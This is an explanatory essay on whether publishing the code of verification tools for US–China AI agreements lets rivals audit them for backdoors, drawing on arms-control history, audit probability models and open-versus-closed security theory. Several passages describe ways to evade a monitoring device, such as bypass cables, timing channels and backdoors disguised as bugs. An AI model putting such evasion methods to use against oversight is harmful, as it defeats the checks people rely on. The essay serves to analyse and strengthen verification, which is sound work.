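# Publishing Verification Tools So That Rivals Can Audit Them for Security Flaws

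## What are verification tools, and why would a rival distrust them?

A verification tool is software or equipment that produces evidence of whether a party is keeping an agreement. Arms control has relied on such tools since the Cold War. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a network of 300 sensor stations that detect the acoustic waves and airborne particles from nuclear tests. Those stations work at a distance, but other tools have to be installed inside a rival's buildings, near things the rival wants to keep secret, and these cause most of the distrust.

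The *host* (computer scientists say "prover") is the party being inspected, and the tool runs on its site. The *inspector* (or "verifier") is the party that relies on the result. In a reciprocal agreement, each country is both host and inspector. Neither party has much reason to trust equipment that the other supplied. One proposed solution is to publish the tools' code and designs so that both parties, and any outsider with the skill, can search them for flaws and hidden traps.

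### A device in a data centre

An agreement on artificial intelligence might allow certain data centres to run finished AI models for users but not to train new ones. The hardware firm Amodo, which is building a pilot system, includes a claim of compliance with this sort of rule among its examples in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. An inspector could check such a claim by reading everything on the machines, but no host would allow that, because they hold a company's models, its customers' data and perhaps military work.

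The parties fit a device to the cables that carry data into and out of the building to check whether the computers inside did only permitted work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out the requirements for one version. The device captures all the traffic and computes a *hash* of each piece, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal what they contain. The host stores the data, and only the hashes go to the inspector. From time to time, the inspector picks some hashes and the host produces the matching data. Both go into a separate group of computers that the inspector trusts but cannot read the data from. A program there can rerun a sample of the recorded work and compare the results, a method that the US think tank IFP calls spot checks in an August 2026 report on automated AI research. If the host had replaced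 the record of a forbidden training run with an innocent one, the swap would be detected because the new record would not match the original hash.

Each report could also carry a *digital signature*. The device uses a secret number, the key, to compute a tag for the report. Anyone with the matching public number can confirm that the tag was made with that key and that nobody has altered the report since. The signature doesn't show that the report is true, because a device with bad software can put a valid signature on a false report.

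### Two opposite fears

The inspector fears that the host can make the device falsely report compliance. The host controls the building, the power and the cables, and may have the device to itself for months. It might run a cable that bypasses the device, change the software so that the device skips certain traffic, or hide undeclared work inside traffic that looks ordinary, for instance by encoding information in the timing of messages.

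The host has the reverse problem, because all its traffic passes through a box that sends a stream of numbers to a rival. Hashes and encrypted secrets both look random, so a doctored device could send stolen data in place of hashes, and nobody could tell by looking at the stream. If it sent a million hashes a day at 32 bytes each, a common length, it could instead send out 32 million bytes of stolen data a day. A host that knows exactly what the device should compute can check for this by computing the hashes from its own copy of the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the more general point that a host able to predict what the inspector will extract can check the content of what leaves the building as well as the amount. A box wired into the network may also give a rival a way in, and Baker expects the users of AI chips to object to verification for fear of sabotage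 as well as spying.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a system do something it should not. Most vulnerabilities are accidental, but a *backdoor* is one that somebody put in on purpose, and a verification backdoor lets a party fake compliance. Accidental flaws and backdoors can be hard to tell apart, since a missing check in one line of code may be a programmer's mistake or a deliberate plant. A system's *attack surface* is all the points at which an attacker could try to interfere with it, and most added features enlarge it. For the data-centre device, the attack surface includes the network ports, the software update procedure, the chip that holds the signing key, the factory and the people who install the device.

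Both sides' distrust is reasonable. As IFP points out, they each have strong incentives to break any agreement that needs verification technology, and tampering with the technology is one way to do so.

### Authentication and certification

Arms-control engineers call the assurances that would answer these fears *authentication* and *certification*. Authentication gives the inspector confidence that what the tool reports is true, and certification gives the host confidence that the tool is safe and reveals only what the parties agreed. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, observe that either one is fairly easy to achieve alone, but achieving both at once is hard.

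The inspector and the host each want to be the last to examine a verification device in private, but only one of them can be. If the inspector builds the device, the host receives a box from a rival that might contain a hidden transmitter. The host can take it apart to check, but then the inspector has to wonder what the host changed. If the host builds it, the same problem arises with the roles reversed. MacArthur and colleagues give a real example of each arrangement. In most inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the inspecting side designs, builds and authenticates the equipment, and the host then gets an opportunity to certify it. With some equipment for measuring nuclear warhead material behind an information barrier, which shows only an agreed result such as a green or red light, the host designs, builds and certifies the equipment, and the inspector's opportunity to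 authenticate it is often very constrained.

The host seems to have the advantage, since it demands total confidence while the inspector settles for what the paper calls "appropriate" confidence. MacArthur and colleagues think this balances out because the host will be the inspector on the return visit, and because either party can veto a design, so a tool that satisfies only one side never reaches the site. They also bar both parties from using "black boxes", meaning any part of the design that the other side does not fully understand.

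Their argument assumes that both governments are committed to the agreement and leaves out the case in which one is not. That is a major omission for AI, because Washington and Beijing each fear that the other would sign and then cheat.

### Publishing a tool and publishing a model

*Open source* code is code that its owners publish for anyone to read, test and reuse. For the data-centre device, the term could cover the program that computes the hashes, the program that checks them and, by extension, the circuit drawings. It would not cover the traffic the device measures, just as a manufacturer can publish a breathalyser's design without publishing any driver's reading.

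The term can be confusing because in discussions of AI it usually refers to models. Here it refers to the device's code, which a government could publish in full while keeping every model in the country secret. The Associated Press uses the usual sense in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) when it contrasts China's open-source models with America's mostly closed ones. A model's *weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training produces, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. Whether companies should release weights was a separate dispute in the summer of 2026, in which Anthropic denied ever having advocated a ban, according to the programmer and blogger Willison.

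### Why access is so hard to grant

The host's fear of exposing its weaknesses to inspectors is much older than AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states hardly ever agree to stop arms races, even though the races are expensive and a deal would leave both sides richer. A state could dispel fears that it was secretly cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because the access that reveals compliance also reveals weaknesses, which the other side can exploit in a war or a renewed arms race.

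They put this into a model in which one state may arm in secret and the other monitors it. The first state has no reason to cheat covertly when

$\delta[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]S \ge \delta\lambda G - k$

The right side is what a cheat stands to gain. $G$ is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished, $\lambda$ is the chance that the secret effort succeeds in a given period, and $k$ is the cost of the effort. The left side is what the cheat stands to lose. $S$ is the value that the deal creates and the monitoring state can withdraw. The term in brackets is the chance of discovery, which happens if the effort succeeds and the new weapons become obvious, or if it has not yet succeeded but the monitors detect it anyway, with probability $\tau$. The factor $\delta$ discounts the future.

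With invented values of $\lambda = 0.1$, $S = 10$, $G = 40$ and $k = 1$, and $\delta$ close to 1, monitoring has to catch a secret effort about 22% of the time. Doubling the prize, $G$, to 80 raises the required detection rate to 67%.

That is the minimum openness a deal needs. There is also a maximum, because the more the monitoring state learns, the better it would do in a conflict, and past some point it would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. A deal that depends on the host's cooperation is possible only if the minimum does not exceed the maximum. If monitoring revealed nothing of military use beyond whether the host was complying, there would be no maximum, and in the model a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

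Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their starkest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspections, almost always at places such as presidential palaces and the premises of the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both concealing weapons work and protecting Saddam Hussein. He had reason to suspect the inspectors, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior US officials read the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

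The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went better. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then concluded that the United States could not accept such inspections itself. They later offered access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without exposing the technical details of permitted missiles. Because the sensor was well designed, the host could safely give more assurance.

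The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so the trade-off was present in important cases. It is harder to say how much of each failure it explains. Earlier scholars put more of the blame on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks are hard to satisfy because the trade-off is severe. They also consider having a neutral third party do the monitoring, but warn that this works only if both sides believe the third party is impartial and that the rival has not penetrated it. The data-centre device is in effect such a third party, so it raises the same two doubts.

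In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the trade-off directly to AI. Someone who monitors a large cluster of AI chips could learn how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites support national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Even a narrow, truthful output reveals something. A series of compliance reports may show the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and the inspector can store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. Publishing the tool's code would not stop this leak, because the tool reveals the information even when it works as intended. Daley therefore asks for a design that separates the compliance claim from everything else and lets the host check what the tool collected, kept and disclosed, which he calls filterability. He regards it as conjecture that anyone can achieve this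 against a hostile state.

### The dispute in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, especially development in which AI systems design their successors. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A company or country that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so each would want evidence that the others had slowed too.

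David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks such evidence can't be obtained in China's case. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News in September, according to the Associated Press. He was contrasting the situation with the nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union, and he added that China had already rejected a slowdown. Fortune (2026) had noted in May that Sacks no longer held his official post as AI adviser but still influenced policy, so his words are a good guide to the views of people around the president but not a formal US position.

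Diplomacy since then has not tested his claim. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither includes any means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In November, the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in major military decisions. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

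Others believe that engineers can build what Sacks says is missing. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be comparable to those that nuclear arms control overcame. He finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, though this would not count violations that nobody discovered. Amodo, which has a commercial interest in the answer, also says verification is possible. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more guarded. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by American, Chinese and other authors, they write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing.

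The two camps agree more than they seem to about the state of the technology today. IFP wants Washington to invest heavily in verification, but it also says that none of the methods is mature and that, by an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on them. The camps disagree about what a few years of work could change. Even if a device were finished, someone would have to supply it, and neither government has reason to accept one on the other's word.

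## Why is publishing the tools expected to build trust?

The two governments could avoid choosing a supplier by building the device together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) consider the risk that joint work on AI safety could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival an opening to do harm. The researchers judge verification to be one of the safer areas for cooperation, partly because a method for proving how much computing power a training run used doesn't make anyone's AI better.

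The last of these risks, the opportunity to do harm, includes the possibility that a partner could secretly build "verification backdoors" into the tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open, "for example, open-source with significant bug bounties", so that someone is more likely to discover the attempt. (A bug bounty is a payment offered to anyone who reports a vulnerability.) They add only that hiding a backdoor would be much harder in some mechanisms than in others.

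*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes attaching a small processor to each AI chip to monitor the chip's work and check it against agreed rules. The system would be open source and auditable to give people confidence that it has no backdoors. Its requirements address both sides' fears by ruling out hidden means of surveillance or control, as well as deliberate flaws that let insiders get around the rules.

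Spelled out, the argument for publication has five steps, most of which need a premise:

1. The parties can publish the tool's design without weakening it. This is true only if the tool's security depends on a few secrets, such as keys, and not on attackers' ignorance of how it works.
2. People search the published design for flaws. Some of them have to be competent and have a reason to spend the time.
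3. If there is a backdoor, they have a good chance of finding it. The backdoor has to be visible in what the parties published, and the searchers must not all miss the same things.
4. When several searches find nothing, everyone can be more confident that nothing is there.
5. A party that expects the search will hesitate to plant a backdoor at all. Discovery has to cost it something, so others must be able to blame it.

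All this concerns the design. Whether the box in the data centre matches the design is a separate problem.

### Keeping the secrets few

The idea that a system should survive publication goes back to 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire*. One was that the system should not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By "system" he meant the tables, code dictionaries and machines that officers used, not the key, which the correspondents could change at will. He reasoned that if many officers carried secret equipment, the enemy might capture it in any battle, so the need for secrecy more or less limited encrypted messages to commanders-in-chief.

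In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) gives the principle's modern version, which is that the security of a cipher system must lie only in the choice of keys, and everyone should consider the rest public knowledge. Designers are meant to work under that assumption but don't have to publish anything, though a system that meets the standard should lose little security if somebody does publish its details. Petitcolas adds more broadly that every secret in a security system is a possible point of failure, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

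A verification device is an extreme case, because the rival has it from the first day. For the data-centre device, the principle allows two main secrets: the key that signs the reports, and the inspector's choice of which hashes to check, which the host must not learn until it has committed to a record. A device that caught cheats only because the host didn't know which cables it watched would violate the principle, because the host could evade it after finding out once.

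Some tests have secret contents too. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) points out that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and that a host who has seen the questions can prepare a model to pass. The parties could publish the program that runs the tests but keep the questions secret, as they would keys, and change them often. Harack describes a demonstration along these lines by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, which showed how organisations could inspect one another's code and then run it on data that each kept private.

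Kerckhoffs had an easier problem in one respect, because his correspondents were on the same side and could share a key. The device's signing key has to stay secret from the host, who can take the device apart.

### Who gets to check

An open design lets each party check the tool for itself. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made this point in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which Levchenko (2017) excerpts in *Principles* for a computer security course. They wrote that any sceptical user could convince himself that the system was adequate, and that many reviewers could examine it without endangering the safeguards. They also acknowledged an opposing view, common among people used to military security, that a secret design makes attackers more likely to get caught.

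Harack notes that all parties can inspect code "down to the byte" to check that it keeps and sends only what the job requires, but nobody can guarantee what a human inspector will remember after touring a data centre. The two governments could get this assurance without publishing anything, by showing each other their code in private.

Publication also lets outsiders check the tools, which matters because each government has a motive to misreport what it finds. If Beijing announced a flaw in an American design, Washington might call the claim a pretext for leaving the agreement. If the design were public, a university in a third country could run the code and see whether the flaw was real. Outsiders may also find flaws that both governments missed, or that one government found and kept secret to exploit.

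### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that the other side planted a backdoor in the tool. Three teams audit the code. Each would find the backdoor half the time if it were there, and all three report nothing.

Imagine 1,000 tools in this position, 200 of them with a backdoor. One audit would miss 100 of the backdoors, a second would miss 50 of those, and a third would miss 25. The 800 sound tools pass as well. So 825 tools pass all three audits and 25 of them have a backdoor, which is about 3%. In general, if $p$ is the initial suspicion, $d$ is each audit's chance of finding a backdoor and $n$ is the number of clean audits, the remaining suspicion is

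$\frac{p(1-d)^n}{p(1-d)^n + (1-p)}$

This assumes that the audits are independent, meaning that one team's failure to find a backdoor doesn't change the chance that the next team will find it. If all three teams miss the same backdoors, the second and third audits add nothing. Then 900 tools pass, and 100 of them, about 11%, have a backdoor.

The starting point also matters. An inspector who begins at 50% is still at 11% after three clean, fully independent audits and needs five to reach 3%. Audits that would reassure a moderately suspicious government may therefore leave a very suspicious one unwilling to sign, even if both reason correctly from the same results.

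### Deterring a party that fears exposure

Audits can reveal whether a tool has a backdoor, and a government that knows they are coming may decide not to plant one. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) gives a mathematical treatment of parties that are willing to cheat but can be deterred by the risk of being caught.

Cryptographers had usually designed for one of two opponents. A "semi-honest" opponent follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, and a "malicious" one may do anything. Protection against the first takes little computation but is weak, and protection against the second was often too slow to use. Aumann and Lindell added the *covert adversary*, which will cheat in any way it can but doesn't want to get caught. They thought this described many businesses, politicians and diplomats.

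Their guarantee uses a number between 0 and 1 called the deterrence factor, $\varepsilon$. If an attempt to cheat has a probability $p$ of succeeding, the honest parties will detect cheating with a probability of at least $\varepsilon p$, so the minimum chance of being caught rises in proportion to the chance of success.

One of their protocols creates that risk with little extra work. One party prepares several scrambled copies of a program, and the other opens all but one to check that they are correct, then uses the remaining copy. If the first party doctors a single copy, it escapes detection only if that copy stays closed. With a similar precaution for the program's input data, the deterrence factor is one half for three copies and about nine tenths for ten.

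*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, applies the idea to data centres. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the rule is that cheating pays only if

$G > d \times C$

where $G$ is the gain from cheating, $d$ is now the overall chance of detection and $C$ is the cost of getting caught. The three independent audits above have a combined detection chance of 87.5%, so a backdoor would pay only if the gain were more than seven eighths of the cost of exposure.

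That rule assumes the cheat keeps the gain after getting caught, which overstates the incentive to cheat in one important case. Aumann and Lindell observe that bank robbers would be less deterred if they could keep the money. Under their strictest definition, a cheat who gets caught learns nothing. A backdoor is similarly worthless if auditors find it before anyone installs the tool, so planting one is then worthwhile only if $(1-d)G > dC$. With a detection chance of 87.5%, the gain would have to be more than seven times the loss from exposure. This is a good reason to finish the audits before deployment.

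The gain from cheating might still be large enough to outweigh the risk of being caught. Aumann and Lindell don't assume that a covert adversary would give up any gain, however large, to avoid detection, and a government that expected secret AI development to give it a decisive military lead might accept a high risk of embarrassment. That risk is probably a stronger deterrent when cheating would bring only a modest advantage.

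### Will competent people look?

Publishing code lets people read it, but they may not take the time to do so. If the three auditors each had a 10% chance of finding the backdoor instead of 50%, three clean audits would lower the suspicion only from 20% to about 15%. It would take 20 such audits to reach 3%.

If nobody audits the tools, ordinary use won't reveal their security flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder explained that normal users don't notice improper ways into a system because they don't try them. Somebody has to read the software line by line and examine the hardware, which is practical only if the design is small and simple. The program that computes hashes in the data-centre device might be small enough. The program that reruns AI workloads to check them will probably be much larger.

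Money is another difficulty. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a companion to the chip proposal, that open-source security projects usually have limited resources, though governments and philanthropists could easily change that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) plans for opposing states that may spend billions of dollars on defeating verification.

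Bounties motivate people to look for flaws, and because they pay for results, they can attract people whom neither government would have thought to hire. But bounty hunters need to expect to find something, and weeks of work on a well-made tool will probably earn them nothing. The parties would therefore also need to pay some auditors for their time, whether or not they find a flaw. Aarne and Petrie would also let security researchers obtain randomly chosen devices and attack them. This could reveal physical weaknesses that a circuit diagram doesn't show. All of this assumes that whoever finds a flaw reports it rather than selling it to an attacker.

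### Do the auditors miss the same things?

Auditors who learned from the same textbooks and use the same software to search for bugs will tend to overlook the same flaws, and more audits don't solve this. Suppose one in five planted backdoors is of a kind no auditor knows how to recognise. In the example of 1,000 tools, 40 backdoors would get through however many teams looked, and the suspicion could never fall below about 5%.

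A deliberate backdoor is likely to be harder to find than an accidental bug, because the person planting it can choose one that is hard to find and try every known auditing method on it before submitting the code. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* raises a related worry, that an attacker can rehearse in secret on replicas of the equipment and use only the attacks that prove reliable. An audit team's record with accidental bugs is therefore likely to overstate its chance of finding a backdoor.

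The rivals themselves may be the best source of independent audits. Chinese and American government auditors have different training and tools, and each side has a strong reason to find any flaws the other planted. But either side may keep a flaw secret for its own use, so it makes sense to have neutral auditors as well.

The parties can also limit the damage from a backdoor that auditors miss. Aarne and Petrie suggest running everything through two processors, one from each bloc, that implement the same specification, and locking the device if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor would then work only if the other had a matching flaw. They think doubling the components could be affordable if it raised the security overhead from, say, 5% of the cost of an AI chip to 10%. The precaution works only if the two versions share little code, so it conflicts with the simplest form of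 publication, in which everyone adopts the same public program. The parties could instead publish a common specification and let each side write and publish its own version, but auditors would then have twice as much to read.

### Backdoor or mistake?

If an auditor finds a flaw that would let the host fake compliance, the programmers who wrote that part could say it was a mistake, and they may be telling the truth.

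A programming competition in 2015 showed how well this excuse can work. The Underhanded C Contest asks for innocent-looking code in the programming language C that secretly does something harmful. That year the organiser, Scott Craver of Binghamton University, worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction. Contestants had to write a rigged program for checking whether an object contained nuclear material under a disarmament treaty. Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, counted more than 40 entries and called them all high quality. NTI wrote in *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* that the judges looked for brevity, readability and "plausible deniability of the intended error".

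The winner, Linus Åkesson, describes the aim in *Faking Fissile Material* as a program that would pass a code review and whose secret behaviour its author could explain away as a bug. In his program, one file passed eight-byte numbers to a function in another file that expected four-byte numbers. As The Register (2016) explained, the program therefore read only the first half of the measurements and misread each number as two. A country could then pass off an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead if it added a harmless substance that produced the right false reading.

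The contest shows that a skilled programmer can make a treaty-breaking backdoor look like an ordinary mistake, even in a short program. It doesn't measure how often careful auditors would miss such code, because the judges knew that every entry had a trick in it.

Publishing the tools solves part of the problem of proving cheating to others. In the basic covert-adversary model, an honest party that detects cheating cannot prove it to a judge or anyone else. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the model so that the honest party also gets a certificate that it can publish and that nobody can forge to frame the innocent. Published code is a little like that certificate because anyone can use it to confirm that a flaw exists. A public record of changes may also show which contributor introduced the flaw, but neither the code nor the record shows that the contributor did so deliberately.

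Aarne and Petrie would have the partners justify every design choice to each other in detail. If a partner can't explain why it preferred one option to the alternatives, the others can reject the choice without proving bad intent. This should work well for decisions such as which algorithm to use. It would work less well against Åkesson's trick, which looks like a careless mistake rather than a design choice. Strict coding rules would help more there, such as requiring a programming language that rejects mismatched number types.

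Whether a flaw was deliberate hardly matters for the auditors' own purposes, because the engineers will repair it either way, but it does matter for deterrence. If others would believe that a discovered backdoor was deliberate only one time in five, the expected loss from discovery falls to a fifth. In the earlier example, the gain would then have to be only 1.4 times the loss from exposure, instead of seven times, to make planting a backdoor worthwhile.

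The parties also cannot restore the deterrent by treating every flaw as an act of bad faith. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the inspector treated every fault in working equipment as a violation. It proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what ordinary faults look like, and agreeing on a procedure in which the host discloses more and more until the parties can tell error from malice. A similar procedure for flaws in published code could also consider each contributor's record, because a government could explain away one useful flaw as a programmer's mistake more easily than several that would all help it cheat.

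## Does publication help attackers more than auditors?

Publishing a tool's code makes it easier for auditors to find and report flaws, which is the argument for publication, but it also makes it easier for attackers to find and exploit them. Whether publication makes the tool safer depends on which group it helps more.

### Why secrecy might make no difference

Programmers write *source code*, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into machine instructions that are much harder to follow. The owner of a *closed* program releases only the machine instructions. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson uses λ (unrelated to the λ in Coe and Vaynman's model) for how many times longer it takes to find a flaw without the source code. He cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems, then proves that, under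 ideal conditions, λ has no effect on security.

The proof uses a standard model of how software improves with testing. Suppose a flaw turns up on average ε times per hour of random testing. After $t$ hours, the chance that nobody has found it is $e^{-\varepsilon t}$, and as long as it remains, it adds ε to the rate at which the program fails. Programs contain flaws of every difficulty. Anderson argues that, over the range that matters in practice, about as many flaws take 10 to 100 hours to find as take 100 to 1,000 hours, and so on up the scale. The number of flaws near any given ε is then proportional to 1/ε. If $K$ is the constant of proportion, the failure rate after $t$ hours of testing and repair is

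$\int_0^\infty \varepsilon \cdot \frac{K}{\varepsilon} \cdot e^{-\varepsilon t}\,d\varepsilon = \frac{K}{t}$

If $K$ is 1, a program needs 10,000 hours of testing before it runs 10,000 hours between failures. In security, a failure occurs when an attacker finds a flaw that the testers missed.

Now suppose the program is closed to everybody. Testers and attackers both find each flaw λ times more slowly, so ε becomes ε/λ in both places where it describes someone's search:

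$\int_0^\infty \frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda} \cdot \frac{K}{\varepsilon} \cdot e^{-\varepsilon t/\lambda}\,d\varepsilon = \frac{K}{\lambda} \cdot \frac{\lambda}{t} = \frac{K}{t}$

Withholding the source code slows testers and attackers by the same factor, λ, so the two effects cancel. If λ is 5, then 10,000 hours of testing without the source code do only as much good as 2,000 hours with it. The testers therefore leave five times as much for attackers to find, but the attackers find it at a fifth of the speed.

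Secrecy does help if it slows only the attackers. If the testers have the source code and the attackers don't, the failure rate drops to $K/\lambda t$. A software company's own staff have this advantage, but Anderson thinks it soon disappears in a mass-market product, because tens of thousands of outside trial users without the source code will do far more testing than a few dozen employees.

A verification tool doesn't have that many users, so professional auditors would do nearly all the testing, and keeping the code from attackers could be worth close to the full λ. But the attacker that worries an inspector most is the host, which would get the code anyway under MacArthur and colleagues' ban on black boxes, so publication doesn't make its work any easier. Publication does help third countries, criminals and freelance researchers. They have less reason to attack the tool, although they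 could sell what they find to a government with more reason to attack it.

### When one side gains more

The proof assumes that there are enough flaws for statistics to apply, that the flaws are independent of one another, that people find them at random, and that engineers fix each one immediately. Much of Anderson's paper is about how these assumptions fail in practice.

The λ cancels only because the failure rate falls in exact proportion to $1/t$, which requires a large supply of flaws that get steadily harder to find. A small verification tool probably doesn't have that many. A program of a few thousand lines might have just one serious flaw. Say it takes an average of 1,000 hours to find with the source code and 5,000 hours without. After 500 hours of auditing, secrecy is safer, because the flaw is probably still there in both cases and an attacker without the code needs five times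 as long to find it. After 5,000 hours, auditors with the source code have a 99% chance of having found the flaw, and auditors without it only 63%. An attacker's chance of success in the next hour is then about 11 times higher if the program is closed. Under these assumptions, publishing a small tool is safer only if people audit it for more than about 2,000 hours.

The evidence on large programs is mixed. Anderson cites work by Eric Rescorla in which finding vulnerabilities reduced the supply so slowly that the rate of discovery may have been constant. A constant rate would favour secrecy, because more testing would not improve security, while secrecy would still slow attackers. But in a dissertation that examines the operating system OpenBSD, Ozment found evidence that discoveries were becoming rarer.

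Delays in repair favour attackers. According to Anderson, IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time someone reported them. Repairs to a verification tool might also be slow. An update is an easy way to slip in a backdoor, so each government would want to examine a patch before letting it onto the device. Meanwhile, anyone could learn about the flaw from the public record.

Other departures from the ideal favour publication. Programmers may work more carefully when they know strangers will read their code. Hostile testers are also much better at finding flaws than evaluators paid by the vendor, and a rival government is a very hostile tester.

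Anderson also describes the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. Their design stayed fairly obscure for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The obscurity had kept away the people who might have reported the flaws earlier. If the same happened to a verification tool, both governments could lose confidence in years of past results at once.

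### One flaw against all of them

The attacker's advantage grows with the number of flaws. Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. An auditor who works for a million hours has only a 0.1% chance of finding that particular flaw.

Hermann Härtig, Claude-Joachim Hamann and Michael Roitzsch build a model around this asymmetry in *The Mathematics of Obscurity* (2010). They mention a comparison with real data in which Anderson's model fitted worst of those tested, and they think it treats attackers and defenders too passively. In their own introductory model, each person gets one look at the code. If there are $e$ flaws, and each attacker has a chance $p$ of finding any particular one, then the chance that at least one of $a$ attackers finds something is

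$1 - (1 - ep)^a$

If there are three flaws and each of 10 attackers has a 1% chance ($p$) of finding any given flaw, each attacker has about a 3% chance of finding at least one. The chance that all 10 find nothing is 74% ($0.97^{10}$), so the chance that at least one attacker finds a flaw is 26%. If the code were closed and λ were 5, $p$ would fall to 0.2% and the chance that any attacker finds a flaw would fall to 6%.

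The auditors have to find all three flaws. If each auditor has a 1% chance of finding each flaw, a hundred of them will find any particular flaw 63% of the time but all three only 25% of the time. It would take about 335 auditors to find all three 90% of the time. Additional auditors help less and less because somebody else is more likely to have already found what they find.

Härtig and colleagues don't take this version very seriously, since people can look more than once and auditors don't need to find everything on the first day. They only need to find each flaw before an attacker does. The main model is therefore a daily race. If the attackers as a group have a chance $\hat p$ of finding a given flaw on any day, and the auditors have a chance $\hat q$, the auditors get there first with probability

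$\frac{\hat q(1-\hat p)}{\hat q(1-\hat p)+\hat p}$

If both sides find a flaw on the same day, it counts as a win for the attackers, who can strike immediately while the defenders have to write, test and distribute a repair. The auditors' chance of winning therefore can't exceed $1-\hat p$, because even if they were certain to find the flaw on the first day ($\hat q = 1$), the attackers might find it that day too. For $e$ flaws, the auditors' chance of finding all of them first is at most $(1-\hat p)^e$.

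In one example, a million-line program has 15 vulnerabilities and 500 attackers, and each attacker has a 0.005% chance per day of finding any given vulnerability. If the code is published, the auditors' chance of finding all 15 before the attackers do can't exceed 69%, no matter how many auditors there are. If closing the code made the attackers ten times slower, the limit would rise to 96%. Härtig and colleagues conclude that obscurity can be an effective deterrent and that a large crowd of bug hunters doesn't make up for losing it.

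The limit is so severe because everyone starts searching on the same day and an attacker wins as soon as they find a flaw. Neither has to be true of a verification tool, since the parties can publish the code months before anyone relies on it. An attacker who finds a flaw during that time gains nothing if an auditor also finds it before deployment. Suppose a tool has three flaws, and each day the auditors have a 2% chance of finding each one and the attackers have a 1% chance. If the tool is already in use when the search starts, the auditors find all three before the attackers do only 29% of the time. If they have 180 days before deployment, they find all three 92% of the time, whatever the attackers have found by then. This gives the parties a second reason, besides deterrence, to finish the audits before deployment. The calculation holds only if the auditors can recognise every flaw and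 later updates don't add new ones.

Apart from a short discussion of possible extensions, Härtig and colleagues also ignore malicious insiders, the danger that publication is mainly meant to address. They note that someone who plants a vulnerability doesn't have to search for it. Closing the code therefore wouldn't slow a government that had planted a backdoor in a tool it supplied, but it would make the auditors' work λ times harder. Outside the model, Härtig and colleagues do mention that open source lets countries audit software from potential enemies without trusting a third party.

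### Auditors who keep what they find

In both models, a person is either an attacker or an auditor, but a government auditing its rival's verification tool could be both. If the government finds a flaw, it can report the flaw or keep it secret and use it later to cheat. How long the flaw is likely to stay secret depends on how often other people find the same flaw independently.

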